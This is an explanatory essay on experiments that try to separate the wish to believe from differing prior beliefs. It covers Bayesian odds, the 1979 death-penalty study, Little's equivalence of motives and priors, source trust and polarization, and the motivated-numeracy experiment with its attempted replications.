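# Experiments that separate the wish to believe from differing prior beliefs

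## Beliefs, evidence and directional motives

Motivated reasoning is inference biased toward a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen reported that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking was less persuasive to smokers than to non-smokers. Smokers had something to lose if the report was right, but they may also have thought smoking fairly safe before they saw it. In that case, they judged the report by what they already believed, as the non-smokers did, and their wish for it to be wrong need not have played any part. The psychologist Ziva Kunda raises this doubt about the smoking study and many others in her review of the field, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990).

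During the 1970s, critics argued that subjects' prior beliefs and expectations could also explain the results of every experiment said to show motivated reasoning. Some theorists concluded that experiments could not determine which explanation was right. Later researchers designed experiments to rule out the explanation based on prior beliefs and expectations. Judging whether they succeeded requires a standard for how evidence should affect a belief.

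### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual standard is Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability the person gives it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

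posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the prior odds are 1:1. They then see evidence that turns up 60 per cent of the time when such claims are true and 20 per cent of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the posterior odds are 3:1, a probability of 3/4.

A second person starts at odds of 1:4 (a probability of 0.20) and sees the same evidence. Her posterior odds are 3:4, a probability of about 0.43. Both people have followed the rule exactly and still disagree, so disagreement after shared evidence does not show that anyone has reasoned badly. But both have moved in the same direction, because evidence cannot raise one person's probability and lower another's if they assign it the same likelihood ratio. If they see two findings of equal strength that point opposite ways, the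 factors cancel (3 × 1/3 = 1) and both should end where they began.

### Accuracy motives and directional motives

Kunda distinguishes two kinds of motive that affect reasoning: an *accuracy motive*, which is the wish to reach a true conclusion, whatever it is, and a *directional motive*, which is the wish to reach one particular conclusion. Kunda uses "motivated reasoning" for the effects of both. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that most later authors use the phrase only for cases in which a directional motive dominates, and it has that narrower sense from here on. A person can have both motives at once. For example, someone awaiting a verdict on a business plan may badly want to know the truth and also badly want it to be good news.

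Experimenters create an accuracy motive by giving subjects more reason to avoid a wrong answer without making any one answer more attractive. They might tell subjects that they will have to justify their judgments to other people. In a simulated murder trial, subjects who were told this before seeing the evidence were less likely to give too much weight to whatever came first. The instruction had no effect when it came after the evidence, which suggests that the motive changed how people took the evidence in. In another experiment, though, the same kind of instruction made subjects more likely to moderate their predictions because of irrelevant details. Kunda suspected that a strong accuracy motive might even make a directional bias worse, because a person who thinks harder can build a better case for what she already wants to believe. As of 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

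According to Kunda, people with directional motives search their memory for beliefs and rules of inference with which to argue for the conclusion they want, and they accept it if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that they would have looked for different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. Because they need this support, they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In one study, experimenters led mostly extraverted students to think that introversion helps academic success. These students then rated themselves as less extraverted than students who had heard the opposite, but they still rated themselves as extraverts.

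### When belief and wish point in opposite directions

Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with *confirmation bias*, which is distortion toward what a person already believes, whether or not the person wants it to be true. In most everyday cases the two coincide, because people tend to hold the beliefs they like. They lead to different reactions when a patient expects bad test results but hopes for good ones. If the results are bad, confirmation bias leads her to accept them too readily, while motivated reasoning leads her to look for a laboratory error. If the results are good, these reactions are reversed.

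Early studies of medical news did not separate the wish to believe from differing prior beliefs. Experimenters gave students a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students told they had it rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those told they did not. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but so could the students' prior beliefs about their health. As Kunda points out, students generally assume they are healthier than average, which gives them a reason to mistrust a test that finds them ill.

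In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner studied 590 people at a public cholesterol screening in Berlin and asked them, just before the measurement, what level they expected. Of those who then received an unwelcome reading, 285 had expected one and 128 had not. Afterwards they all rated how likely it was that the result was wrong or a passing fluctuation. People discounted bad news only when it was unexpected. At a second screening six months later, some people got unexpected good news that contradicted their first reading, and they doubted it too. Expectation clearly mattered, but Renner could not assign expectations, and people who expected a high reading may well have had one before.

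An experiment on the 2016 US presidential election found the opposite. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) asked 900 people who they wanted to win and who they believed would win, then showed them evidence for or against the outcome they wanted or expected. People revised their beliefs more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had believed. This is hard to explain as confirmation bias. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on differences in other beliefs, since people who wanted different candidates may also have trusted different sources.

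### The death-penalty experiment

The standard puzzle in this literature is an experiment that did not separate what people believed from what they wished to believe. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed that people with strong opinions accept agreeable evidence at face value and scrutinize the rest, so that mixed evidence moves opposing camps further apart. The appendix to Guess and Coppock (2020), *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gives the procedure and the original figures in detail.

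The experimenters first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They picked 48 students whose three answers were strong and consistent, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student then read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding that it does not. *Evaluating 'Pros' And 'Cons'* (1998) describes one study as comparing crime rates in various states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other as comparing neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better design.

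The students read a card that gave only the first study's result and rated how far it had changed their views. They then read how the researchers had done the work, what critics had said and how the researchers had replied. For example, in the version that Guess and Coppock adapted for a later sample, the researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states and find more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of them. Critics object that ten other pairs might show the opposite. The researchers then compare ten other pairs and find the same pattern in seven. After reading the full account of the first study, the students rated how well it had been conducted and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again rated the change in their views. They then did the same for the second study. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

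| Average rating | Supporters (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty, both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Self-reported change in belief that it deters, both studies | 1.4 | −1.8 |

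Each side preferred the study that agreed with it, although the opponents were unenthusiastic even about theirs. Each side also said the pair of studies had strengthened its view. This is odd under Bayes' rule, because if supporters and opponents had given the pair the same likelihood ratio, their beliefs would have shifted in the same direction or not at all.

After seeing only the results, both groups moved toward what the study had found. Opponents reported a shift of 0.4 points toward the death penalty after the study in its favour, and supporters reported a shift of 0.7 points away from it after the study against. The groups diverged once they had read the details and criticisms. Supporters then reported that the study *against* deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty.

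The split in the ratings has held up well. Guess and Coppock put 118 people through the same procedure online in 2014 and found the same pattern, with larger self-reported shifts than in 1979. The polarization is less certain, because the students estimated their own change of mind. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in self-reported changes, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after mixed evidence, but infrequently. The original design also had no control group, since every student read the same mixture. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies on each side people read, and found that both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence.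 The main thing to explain is therefore why two groups reading the same two studies disagreed so sharply about which was the good one.

### Two readings of the result

On one reading, the students wanted to keep their existing beliefs. They raised reasonable objections, such as a small sample, states not chosen at random, or a failure to control for something important, but they raised them against whichever study contradicted their views, regardless of its method. Kunda also sees the order of events as significant. Students yielded to an unwelcome result when they had no criticisms of it and resisted once they did, as her account of directional motives predicts. She cautions that the experimenters supplied the criticisms, so the experiment cannot show whether the students would have thought of any unprompted.

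The other reading explains the result by prior beliefs alone, without a wish to believe. Someone whose bathroom scale shows that she has lost ten kilos overnight concludes that the scale is broken, even if she would be pleased for it to be right. In the same way, a student with what seem to her good grounds for thinking that executions deter murder has a reason to suspect that a study finding otherwise is flawed. She will look harder for mistakes, and a study of ten pairs of states has plenty to find. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed this extra scrutiny directly. Their subjects spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their prior beliefs, did more to refute them and judged them weaker. Lord, Ross and Lepper referred in their subtitle to the effects of "prior theories", and Kunda, whose paper argues for the power of motives,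 grants that the disagreeable study may simply have seemed less plausible.

This second reading leaves open whether the students were reasonable. They may have relied on their beliefs more than was justified, which would be confirmation bias. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a stricter view, that how a reader rates a study's methods should not depend on its conclusion at all. They also point out that a prior belief is only as good as the way the person formed it.

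### What an experiment would have to know

To choose between these interpretations, an experimenter would need to know each subject's prior, the likelihood ratio of the evidence and the subject's motive. The 1979 experiment did not clearly establish any of the three.

The study measured the strength of the students' beliefs but not as probabilities, so nobody could calculate what they should have believed after seeing the evidence. The experimenters also kept only students whose answers fitted together, which excluded the most informative people, such as a student who opposes executions on moral grounds but thinks they deter crime. Hutmacher and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that asked people separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, and hid the results of a fictitious study from some of them while they judged its methods.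 Belief and wish both contributed to the bias. Even so, people may believe a policy works because they want it to, so the motive may have influenced their beliefs before the experiment began. This is called a *distorted prior*. In *distorted updating*, the motive affects how people interpret each new piece of evidence.

Nobody can say what likelihood ratio the evidence deserves in any experiment that uses realistic studies of real controversies. If a result holds in eight of ten pairs of states, for example, a reader's estimate of the ratio will depend on what else she believes about crime, states and researchers. A different prior can therefore look exactly like a motive.

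The experimenters inferred each student's motive from the side the student was on, and so from the same answers that revealed the student's beliefs. Kunda preferred designs in which the experimenter assigns the motive. In one, which she ran with Klein, subjects expected to play a history trivia game and watched another player get a perfect score. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. Those who expected a partner judged him to be better at history. Because Kunda and Klein assigned these roles at random, the two groups should have held similar beliefs beforehand, so a difference in priors is a poor explanation of the gap. The design does not show how far either group should have changed its beliefs, since one perfect score has no agreed likelihood ratio either.

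## Why a different prior can look exactly like a motive

Even if an experimenter knew the likelihood ratio of the evidence and asked each subject for a probability before and after seeing it, the experimenter could not detect one simple kind of motive. A subject with that motive would give exactly the same answers as someone who has no motive and began with a different prior.

### A wish that multiplies the odds

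One person's evidence so far supports odds of 1:1 on a claim, but she wants the claim to be true, and the wish doubles the odds she gives it. She then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds are now 1 × 3 × 2, or 6:1, a probability of 6/7. A second person does not care whether the claim is true, but he started at odds of 2:1, a probability of 2/3. After the same evidence, his odds are 2 × 3, which is also 6:1.

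Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the factor of 2 could come from either the wish or the prior. This is true however strong the evidence is and whichever side it supports.

| | Before the evidence | After evidence for (ratio 3) | After evidence against (ratio 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive, prior odds 1:1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Wish that doubles the odds, prior odds 1:1 | 2/3 | 6/7 | 2/5 |
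| No motive, prior odds 2:1 | 2/3 | 6/7 | 2/5 |

The first person's wish also affects the belief she reports at the start, so asking for that belief does not reveal the wish. She reports 2/3 and then updates from 2/3 exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Only someone who knew that her earlier evidence supported 1/2 could tell that 2/3 was too high.

### Little's "Fully Bayesian Equivalent"

Little (2021) showed in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that this holds well beyond the simple example. He calls the second person the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" of the first, because the two hold identical beliefs after any *signal* (a piece of evidence that an experimenter gives to a subject). He later developed the argument in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025).

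The model behind the result treats belief as a compromise between accuracy and pleasure. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets it out as follows. For each possibility *i*, let qᵢ be the probability that accuracy alone would support, pᵢ the probability the person settles on, and vᵢ how much she likes believing *i*. She chooses her beliefs to maximize

Σ vᵢpᵢ − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

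The first sum rewards pleasant beliefs. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when her beliefs match the accurate ones and grows as they move away. At the best compromise she gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one possibility to another, which requires vᵢ − log(pᵢ/qᵢ) to be the same for all of them. It follows that pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ × e^vᵢ. Since Bayes' rule makes qᵢ proportional to the prior times the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if *i* is true),

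pᵢ ∝ priorᵢ × likelihoodᵢ × e^vᵢ

A Bayesian whose prior is proportional to priorᵢ × e^vᵢ reaches the same beliefs, whatever the likelihoods are. In the example above, e^v is twice as large for the claim as for its negation.

In Little's model, comparing how supporters of different parties respond to the same information cannot reveal whether they have directional motives, even if the experimenter follows them over time or asks about several related matters. But a critic who shows that a Bayesian could have given the same answers has not ruled out such motives either.

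The result assumes that the wish attaches to states of the world, such as a policy's being good, and not to particular pieces of evidence. It also assumes that the wish keeps the same strength throughout and that the person otherwise reads the evidence correctly. Finally, it depends on the penalty for inaccuracy. *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation* (Acharya, Park and Zaidman, 2025) uses a squared distance instead, which makes the final belief a weighted average of the Bayesian belief and the one the person would like to hold. Suppose the evidence supports 1/2 and she would like to be certain, with a weight of 0.2 on the wish. She reports 0.6 at the start, 0.8 after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and 0.4 after evidence with a ratio of 1/3. A Bayesian who started at 0.6 would move to 0.82 or 0.33. The gap widens as bad news accumulates, because the weighted average can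 never fall below 0.2. An experimenter who knew the likelihood ratios could therefore detect this kind of wish, given enough bad news.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, places the motive later still. In his model the person unconsciously works out a posterior by Bayes' rule, and then accepts whichever hypothesis has the higher expected value, given what she would gain or lose by accepting it if it is true and if it is false. The head of an oil company would lose a great deal by accepting climate change if it turned out to be false, so she is more inclined to believe that it is a hoax than someone with less at stake. Here the algebra leads back to the original problem. As long as a true belief is worth more to her than a false one in either case, she accepts climate change when

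prior odds × likelihood ratio × ratio of the stakes > 1

An observer who hears only which hypothesis she accepts cannot tell whether the stakes or the prior tipped the balance.

Little thinks experimenters can still detect motives by creating them. He cites experiments that randomly assigned people to opposite sides of a legal bargaining exercise or a debate, which gave them different conclusions to hope for. In the logarithmic form of his formula, a person's posterior log odds are the sum of her prior log odds, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the effect of the wish. Random assignment makes the first two terms equal on average across the groups, so a lasting difference in belief must come from the third. This inference fails if the assignment gives people information as well as a motive, for instance if they think the experimenter gave them the stronger side.

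### Distorted priors and distorted updating

Distorted updating can be detected even though, by Little's result, a distorted prior cannot. Suppose the wish doubles the odds each time new evidence arrives. Someone who reports even odds and sees evidence favoring the claim 3:1 moves to 6:1. If she then sees equally strong evidence against the claim, she moves to 6 × 1/3 × 2, or 4:1, although the two findings should have cancelled out. Someone with a distorted prior of 2:1 would have gone up to 6:1 and come back to 2:1. After five such pairs of findings, the person with the distorted prior would still be at 2:1, while the person with distorted updating would have reached 1,024:1.

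A distorted prior also does less harm in the long run than distorted updating. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, consider it nearly impossible to detect from responses to information, but point out that people whose motives distort only their priors will eventually agree if they keep receiving evidence. Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, divide the odds by 59,049, so an initial distortion by a factor of 2 hardly matters after that. With distorted updating, the wish biases how the person interprets every finding, and plentiful mixed evidence makes them more certain.

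The distinction affects how researchers should interpret results that control for what subjects believed beforehand. *Reasoning about climate change* describes correlational work in which partisan bias seemed to increase with cognitive sophistication, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for prior beliefs about the climate. People who reflected more simply gave more weight to those beliefs when they judged new information. The paper argues that an effect of political identity that disappears under this control is not positive evidence of a political motive, since people who only want to be accurate could produce it too.

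The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies disagreement over facts, warns that a motive can also look like a prior. If someone's politics determine both her prior and the likelihood ratio she gives new evidence, she will appear to be judging the evidence by her prior, although neither causes the other. Controlling for the prior would then remove part of the motive's own effect. So if no effect remains after the control, that is evidence against distorted updating, but the motive may still have distorted the prior. If an effect does remain, it may come from distorted updating or from another belief the researchers did not measure.

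The prior most likely to look like a motive is a belief about how far to trust the evidence. The person above treated a ratio of 3 as 6, and a ratio of 1/3 as 2/3. If nobody knows the correct ratios, she can reply that she thinks the favourable source is good and the unfavourable source is poor.

### Trust in the source

That reply can be entirely rational. Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior of 0.9, and knows nothing about a source except that it is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip. If it reports that the claim is true, there are two ways this could have happened:

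- the source is reliable and the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- the source is a coin flip that came up "true": 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The probability that the source is reliable is now 0.45/0.70, or 64 per cent. If the source reports that the claim is false, that probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 17 per cent. For a reader whose prior was 0.1, the probability is 17 per cent after a report that the claim is true and 64 per cent after a report that it is false. Each reader trusts a source that agrees with her about four times as much as one that does not, even though neither wishes the claim to be true or false. This would explain the split in the ratings in the death-penalty experiment.

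It would not explain polarization. Averaged over both possibilities, the source is right three times in four, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 3 for whichever side it supports. The first reader moves from 0.9 to 0.96 after a report that agrees with her and to 0.75 after one that disagrees. The opposing report shifts her belief substantially even though she has just decided that its source is probably worthless. Anyone who looked only at her rating of the source would conclude that she had dismissed it.

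In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler reported a similar pattern of ratings among scientists. He ran a laboratory experiment with graduate students in the sciences and surveyed researchers on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated a study higher when its result agreed with their beliefs. The difference was larger for general judgments, such as the quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Among the students, it was also larger for those with stronger beliefs. Koehler argued that a Bayesian could defend this pattern, but he also gave reasons why scientists should not judge evidence this way.

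One reason is that it is easy to count the prior twice. Suppose a reader at 0.9 hears an uncongenial report, lowers her estimate that the source is reliable to 17 per cent, and only then asks how far the report should move her. Such a source is right about 58 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. She ends at 0.87 instead of 0.75 because she has used her prior first to discredit the source and then again to resist its report. If she makes the same mistake with a congenial report from another source, she gives it a ratio of 4.6 instead of 3. If she judges both sources against her original belief, the two reports together raise her from 0.9 to 0.97, although they should have cancelled out. A reader who started at 0.1 and made the same mistake falls to 0.03. The two readers have polarized on mixed evidence through a reasoning error that doesn't require a wish to believe.

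The same numbers are correct when the source reports on a new subject. Two readers who disagreed about the first claim now trust the source to different degrees, 64 per cent and 17 per cent. If it next reports on something neither has considered, the more trusting reader should give the report a likelihood ratio of 4.6 and the other a ratio of 1.4. This difference would look like partisan bias to an experimenter who knows only which party each reader supports.

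The difference in trust may itself come from a wish. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) gives the example of a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she has abused her office. He has no particular feelings about the newspaper, but if it is biased, the charge may be false. By deciding that it is biased, he can keep his good opinion of the politician and still have a coherent view. Little calls the belief about the politician a core belief and the one about the newspaper an auxiliary belief. Asking people how far they trust a source therefore does not show whether that trust came from a wish.

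It may be rational to discard information that is far from one's prior. According to Little and Nunnari, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) addressed this problem by comparing how people updated on information they received as fact with how they updated when it was only hypothetical and they had less reason to defend themselves against it. People updated less on the real information, particularly when it was unfavourable. Each person's response to the hypothetical information serves as the benchmark, so the experimenter does not have to decide how much the information should change their beliefs. The comparison does not entirely rule out mistrust, since people may doubt a figure that they would accept for the sake of argument.

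### How shared evidence can drive Bayesians apart

Two Bayesians can also move in opposite directions after the same evidence if they disagree about what it means. Suppose two parents want to know whether a local school is good, and both start at even odds. They learn that the school has received extra tutors. One believes the authorities reward successful schools, so thinks good schools are three times as likely as bad ones to get tutors. The other believes the authorities help struggling schools, so thinks bad schools are three times as likely to get them. The first parent now puts the odds at 3:1 that the school is good, and the second at 3:1 that it is bad.

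The next year the school gets more tutors, and both parents treat this as independent evidence. The first moves to 9:1 and the second to 1:9, which are probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each has applied a consistent view about tutors, and that view also explains why they already disagreed after the first announcement. But a researcher who arrived between the two announcements would have found one parent at 0.75 and the other at 0.25, given them the same news, and watched them move further apart. To the researcher, it would look as if each had distorted the news to fit an existing opinion.

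In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp worked out when polarization can be rational, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses, evidence and other relevant facts depend on one another. In some networks, two people with opposing beliefs should both become more confident in their own beliefs after seeing the same data. In others, both should become less confident, or one should become more confident and the other less. Jern and his colleagues reinterpreted several earlier studies of polarization in this way. They also ran an experiment, which suggested that people tend to change their beliefs in the directions they should under this analysis.

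*Apparent Bias* (2019), by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, argues that the polarization found in experiments is often what an unbiased population should show. The evidence in these experiments tends to be equivocal, meaning that its bearing on the main question depends on the answer to another one. For example, a study might compare murder rates before and after a state adopts the death penalty. If murders rise, a reader who thinks states adopt the penalty during crime waves will not count this against deterrence, while a reader who thinks the timing is arbitrary will. An experimenter who asks only about deterrence will miss the readers' different beliefs about timing.

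Unlike the trust calculation, this explanation works only if people on the same side of the main question also tend to agree on the secondary one. That is plausible where the secondary belief led them to their side, as it did for the parents, but an experimenter would have to measure that agreement to be sure.

### Why most people can rate themselves above the median

In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), Benoît and Dubra had earlier made a similar argument about self-assessment, where a motive seems especially obvious. They show that it doesn't prove overconfidence when well over half of drivers consider themselves better than the median driver, as is typical in surveys. Researchers often treat this result as proof because only half of drivers can be better than the median.

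Suppose half of all drivers are skilled and never have accidents, while each of the others has a 40 per cent chance of having one in the first year. New drivers do not know which kind they are, so each starts by giving herself a 50 per cent chance of being skilled. After a year, 80 per cent of drivers have had no accident, and each of them should raise her estimate to 62.5 per cent, because that is the share of accident-free drivers who are skilled. So 80 per cent of drivers correctly conclude from their evidence that they are probably better than the median, while the other 20 per cent know that they are not.

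Stronger claims would be inconsistent with Bayes' rule. In a population of Bayesians who started with the right prior, the average probability of being in the better half must be 50 per cent, as it is here (0.8 × 62.5 per cent, plus nothing from the rest). At most two-thirds of drivers could therefore give themselves a 75 per cent chance. If nine in ten did, some would have to be overconfident. A survey that asks people only whether they are above or below the median does not collect the probabilities needed to detect this. Even when the probabilities do show overconfidence, they do not show that a wish to be good drivers caused it, since people can misjudge themselves for other reasons.

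### The limits of Bayesian explanations

One objection is that a Bayesian account can never fail if its defender may choose whatever prior and likelihood fit the data. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* applies such a defence even to people who continued to believe that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. It describes them as acting rationally on strongly skewed priors. For example, someone who starts out 99.9 per cent confident and treats five dismissals as independent evidence against her view, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, is still about 80 per cent confident. But this does not explain her initial confidence, which may come partly from a wish to believe.

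Bayesian updating cannot explain a few patterns of belief, whatever likelihood we assume. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) cites a theorem by Shmaya and Yariv that gives the condition for some likelihood to reconcile a person's beliefs with Bayes' rule. When a claim is either true or false and a report is either favourable or unfavourable, the prior must lie between the beliefs the two reports would produce. Someone who would grow more confident after either report violates this condition, because she already had reason to be more confident before hearing one.

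Motivated people can easily pass this test, though. The person who doubles her odds with each new piece of evidence goes from 1/2 to 6/7 after a favourable report and to 2/5 after an unfavourable one, and 1/2 lies between them. She behaves exactly like a Bayesian who thinks that favourable reports are rare but strong evidence, appearing 37.5 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 6.25 per cent when it is false. An experimenter could check by asking how often she expects a favourable report. A Bayesian with those beliefs would say about 22 per cent of the time, whereas the correct figure for a source that is right three times in four is 50 per cent. Bohren and Hauser, whose work Noor and Yang also review, add forecasts of this kind to the data a Bayesian account must fit.

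Noor and Yang themselves accept a rationalization only if it comes with a plausible story about why the person misreads the evidence. Their story is partial trust. The person thinks there is a probability τ that the source works as described, and a probability 1 − τ that some other process produced the signal. She then applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood

τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the other process

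If someone trusts a source completely, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so making a signal rarer in the same proportion whether the claim is true or false changes nothing. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity. Someone who doubts the source should respond less to the rarer signal, and a critic cannot adjust that prediction afterwards. Noor and Yang give the example of text messages asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 when not. An acquaintance does so with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 when not. The ratio is 2 in both cases. A scammer always asks, so if there is a 1 per cent chance that the message is a scam, the ratio falls to 1.97 for the family member and 1.01 for the acquaintance. The acquaintance's ratio falls further because a message that an honest sender would rarely send is more likely to have come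 from a scammer.

Noor and Yang prove that someone who violates Homogeneity, but satisfies their other conditions for Bayesian updating, behaves as if she trusted the source only partly. The same τ and the same alternative process must account for her response to every source she might face, which is much stricter than finding some likelihood to fit each response separately. The other non-Bayesian updating rules they compare all keep Homogeneity, so a violation is evidence of mistrust rather than of those rules. Their theorem applies to questions with at least four possible answers, whereas most experiments in this field use claims that are simply true or false. It also doesn't explain why a person mistrusts a source, and the reader who decided that the newspaper was biased might satisfy all its conditions.

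Partial trust is a practical problem even in experiments with artificial evidence, where the experimenter announces exactly how accurate a signal is. Noor and Yang cite one such experiment, in which Hu (2026) found that 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident that signals were generated as described. Subjects may therefore update on a different likelihood ratio from the one the experimenter set.

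## Experiments that swap the conclusion or the party label

Most experiments on political reasoning use realistic evidence instead of signals with an announced accuracy. The experimenter keeps the evidence the same and changes one detail that seems to matter only to someone with a political motive. In *outcome switching*, everyone reads about the same methods or numbers, but the experimenter randomly chooses whether they support one conclusion or its opposite. In a *party-cue* experiment, everyone reads the same content, but the experimenter varies which party endorses it. The death-penalty experiment was an early case of outcome switching, since some students read that a research method had produced evidence for deterrence and others read that the same method had produced evidence against it.

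Neither design requires the experimenter to know how strong the evidence is. If Democrats call a method sound when it shows that gun control works and unsound when it shows the opposite, the quality of the method cannot explain the difference. Researchers disagree about whether a political motive is the only remaining explanation.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used outcome switching to study why Americans disagree about scientific questions even when good evidence is easy to find. If they disagree because they misunderstand the evidence, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and his colleagues favoured another theory, *identity-protective cognition*, which holds that people read evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with their groups. One person's opinion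 about gun control has no effect on crime, but she may lose friends if she holds the wrong one. Someone skilled with numbers therefore has a reason to use that skill to defend her group's position. The directional motive in this theory is to believe what the group believes, which is slightly different from wanting gun control to work.

In the spring of 2013, the polling firm YouGov put a single problem to each of 1,111 US adults. In the non-political version, researchers had tested a new skin cream, and a table showed how many patients' rashes had got better or worse with and without it. Subjects had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who did not. These invented numbers have the same structure:

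| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 50 |
| Did not use it | 90 | 10 |

The right answer is that patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse, since 80 per cent of them got better, compared with 90 per cent of those who did not use it. A subject could wrongly conclude that the cream works by taking either of two shortcuts. One is to look only at the patients who used the cream, of whom 200 got better and 50 got worse. The other is to look only at the patients who got better, of whom 200 used the cream and 90 did not. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts led to the wrong answer. For some subjects they swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer without changing a number.

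In the political version, the rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. The columns counted the cities where crime fell or rose in the following year. The experimenters again swapped the headings for some subjects, which made four versions, and showed each subject one at random. They also measured subjects' politics, combining party and ideology, and their *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

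Fifty-nine per cent of subjects got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 per cent got the skin-cream version right, but only 57 per cent got the gun-control version right. Subjects' politics made no meaningful difference to their skin-cream answers. In the gun-control version, people did better when the right answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points (plus or minus 10) for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, and at 45 points (plus or minus 14) for people who had answered seven.

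The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when they would welcome the right answer. When the right answer was that crime had fallen, a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 points more likely to find it than a less numerate one. When the right answer was that crime had risen, the difference was only 11 points, which could have been due to chance. Conservative Republicans showed the reverse pattern. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation only when they dislike the answer the shortcut gives.

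### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have supported the partisan gap better than the finding that it grows with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning overall but did not reproduce the effect of numeracy. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample was smaller and varied less in numeracy and politics. Sample size matters here because even with 1,111 people, the difference between the two gaps in the original experiment was 20 points with a margin of error of 16.

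In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 people six problems each. The right answer suited liberals in two problems and conservatives in two others, and the remaining two had no political content. Some subjects got easy versions. In one, 20 of 30 patients improved with a skin cream and 15 of 30 without it, and the table included the totals. People did better when the right answer suited their politics, but this advantage did not depend on their numeracy or on how hard the problem was.

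This tested Kahan's explanation only loosely, because comparing the two numbers in the top row now led to the right answer in every problem, so numerate people had no misleading shortcut to avoid. But the gap on the easy problems is a difficulty for Kahan's explanation too, since seeing the right answer took little effort. Baker and colleagues suggest that some subjects may have seen the right answer and deliberately given the wrong one, which would be expressive responding. They also mention a large online replication by Kahan's group with results similar to the original.

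*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other studies that did not find the effect. They include *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, and *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, by Persson and colleagues (2021). In a 2023 study, Stagnaro and colleagues took account of concerns about the earlier replications and still found no effect.

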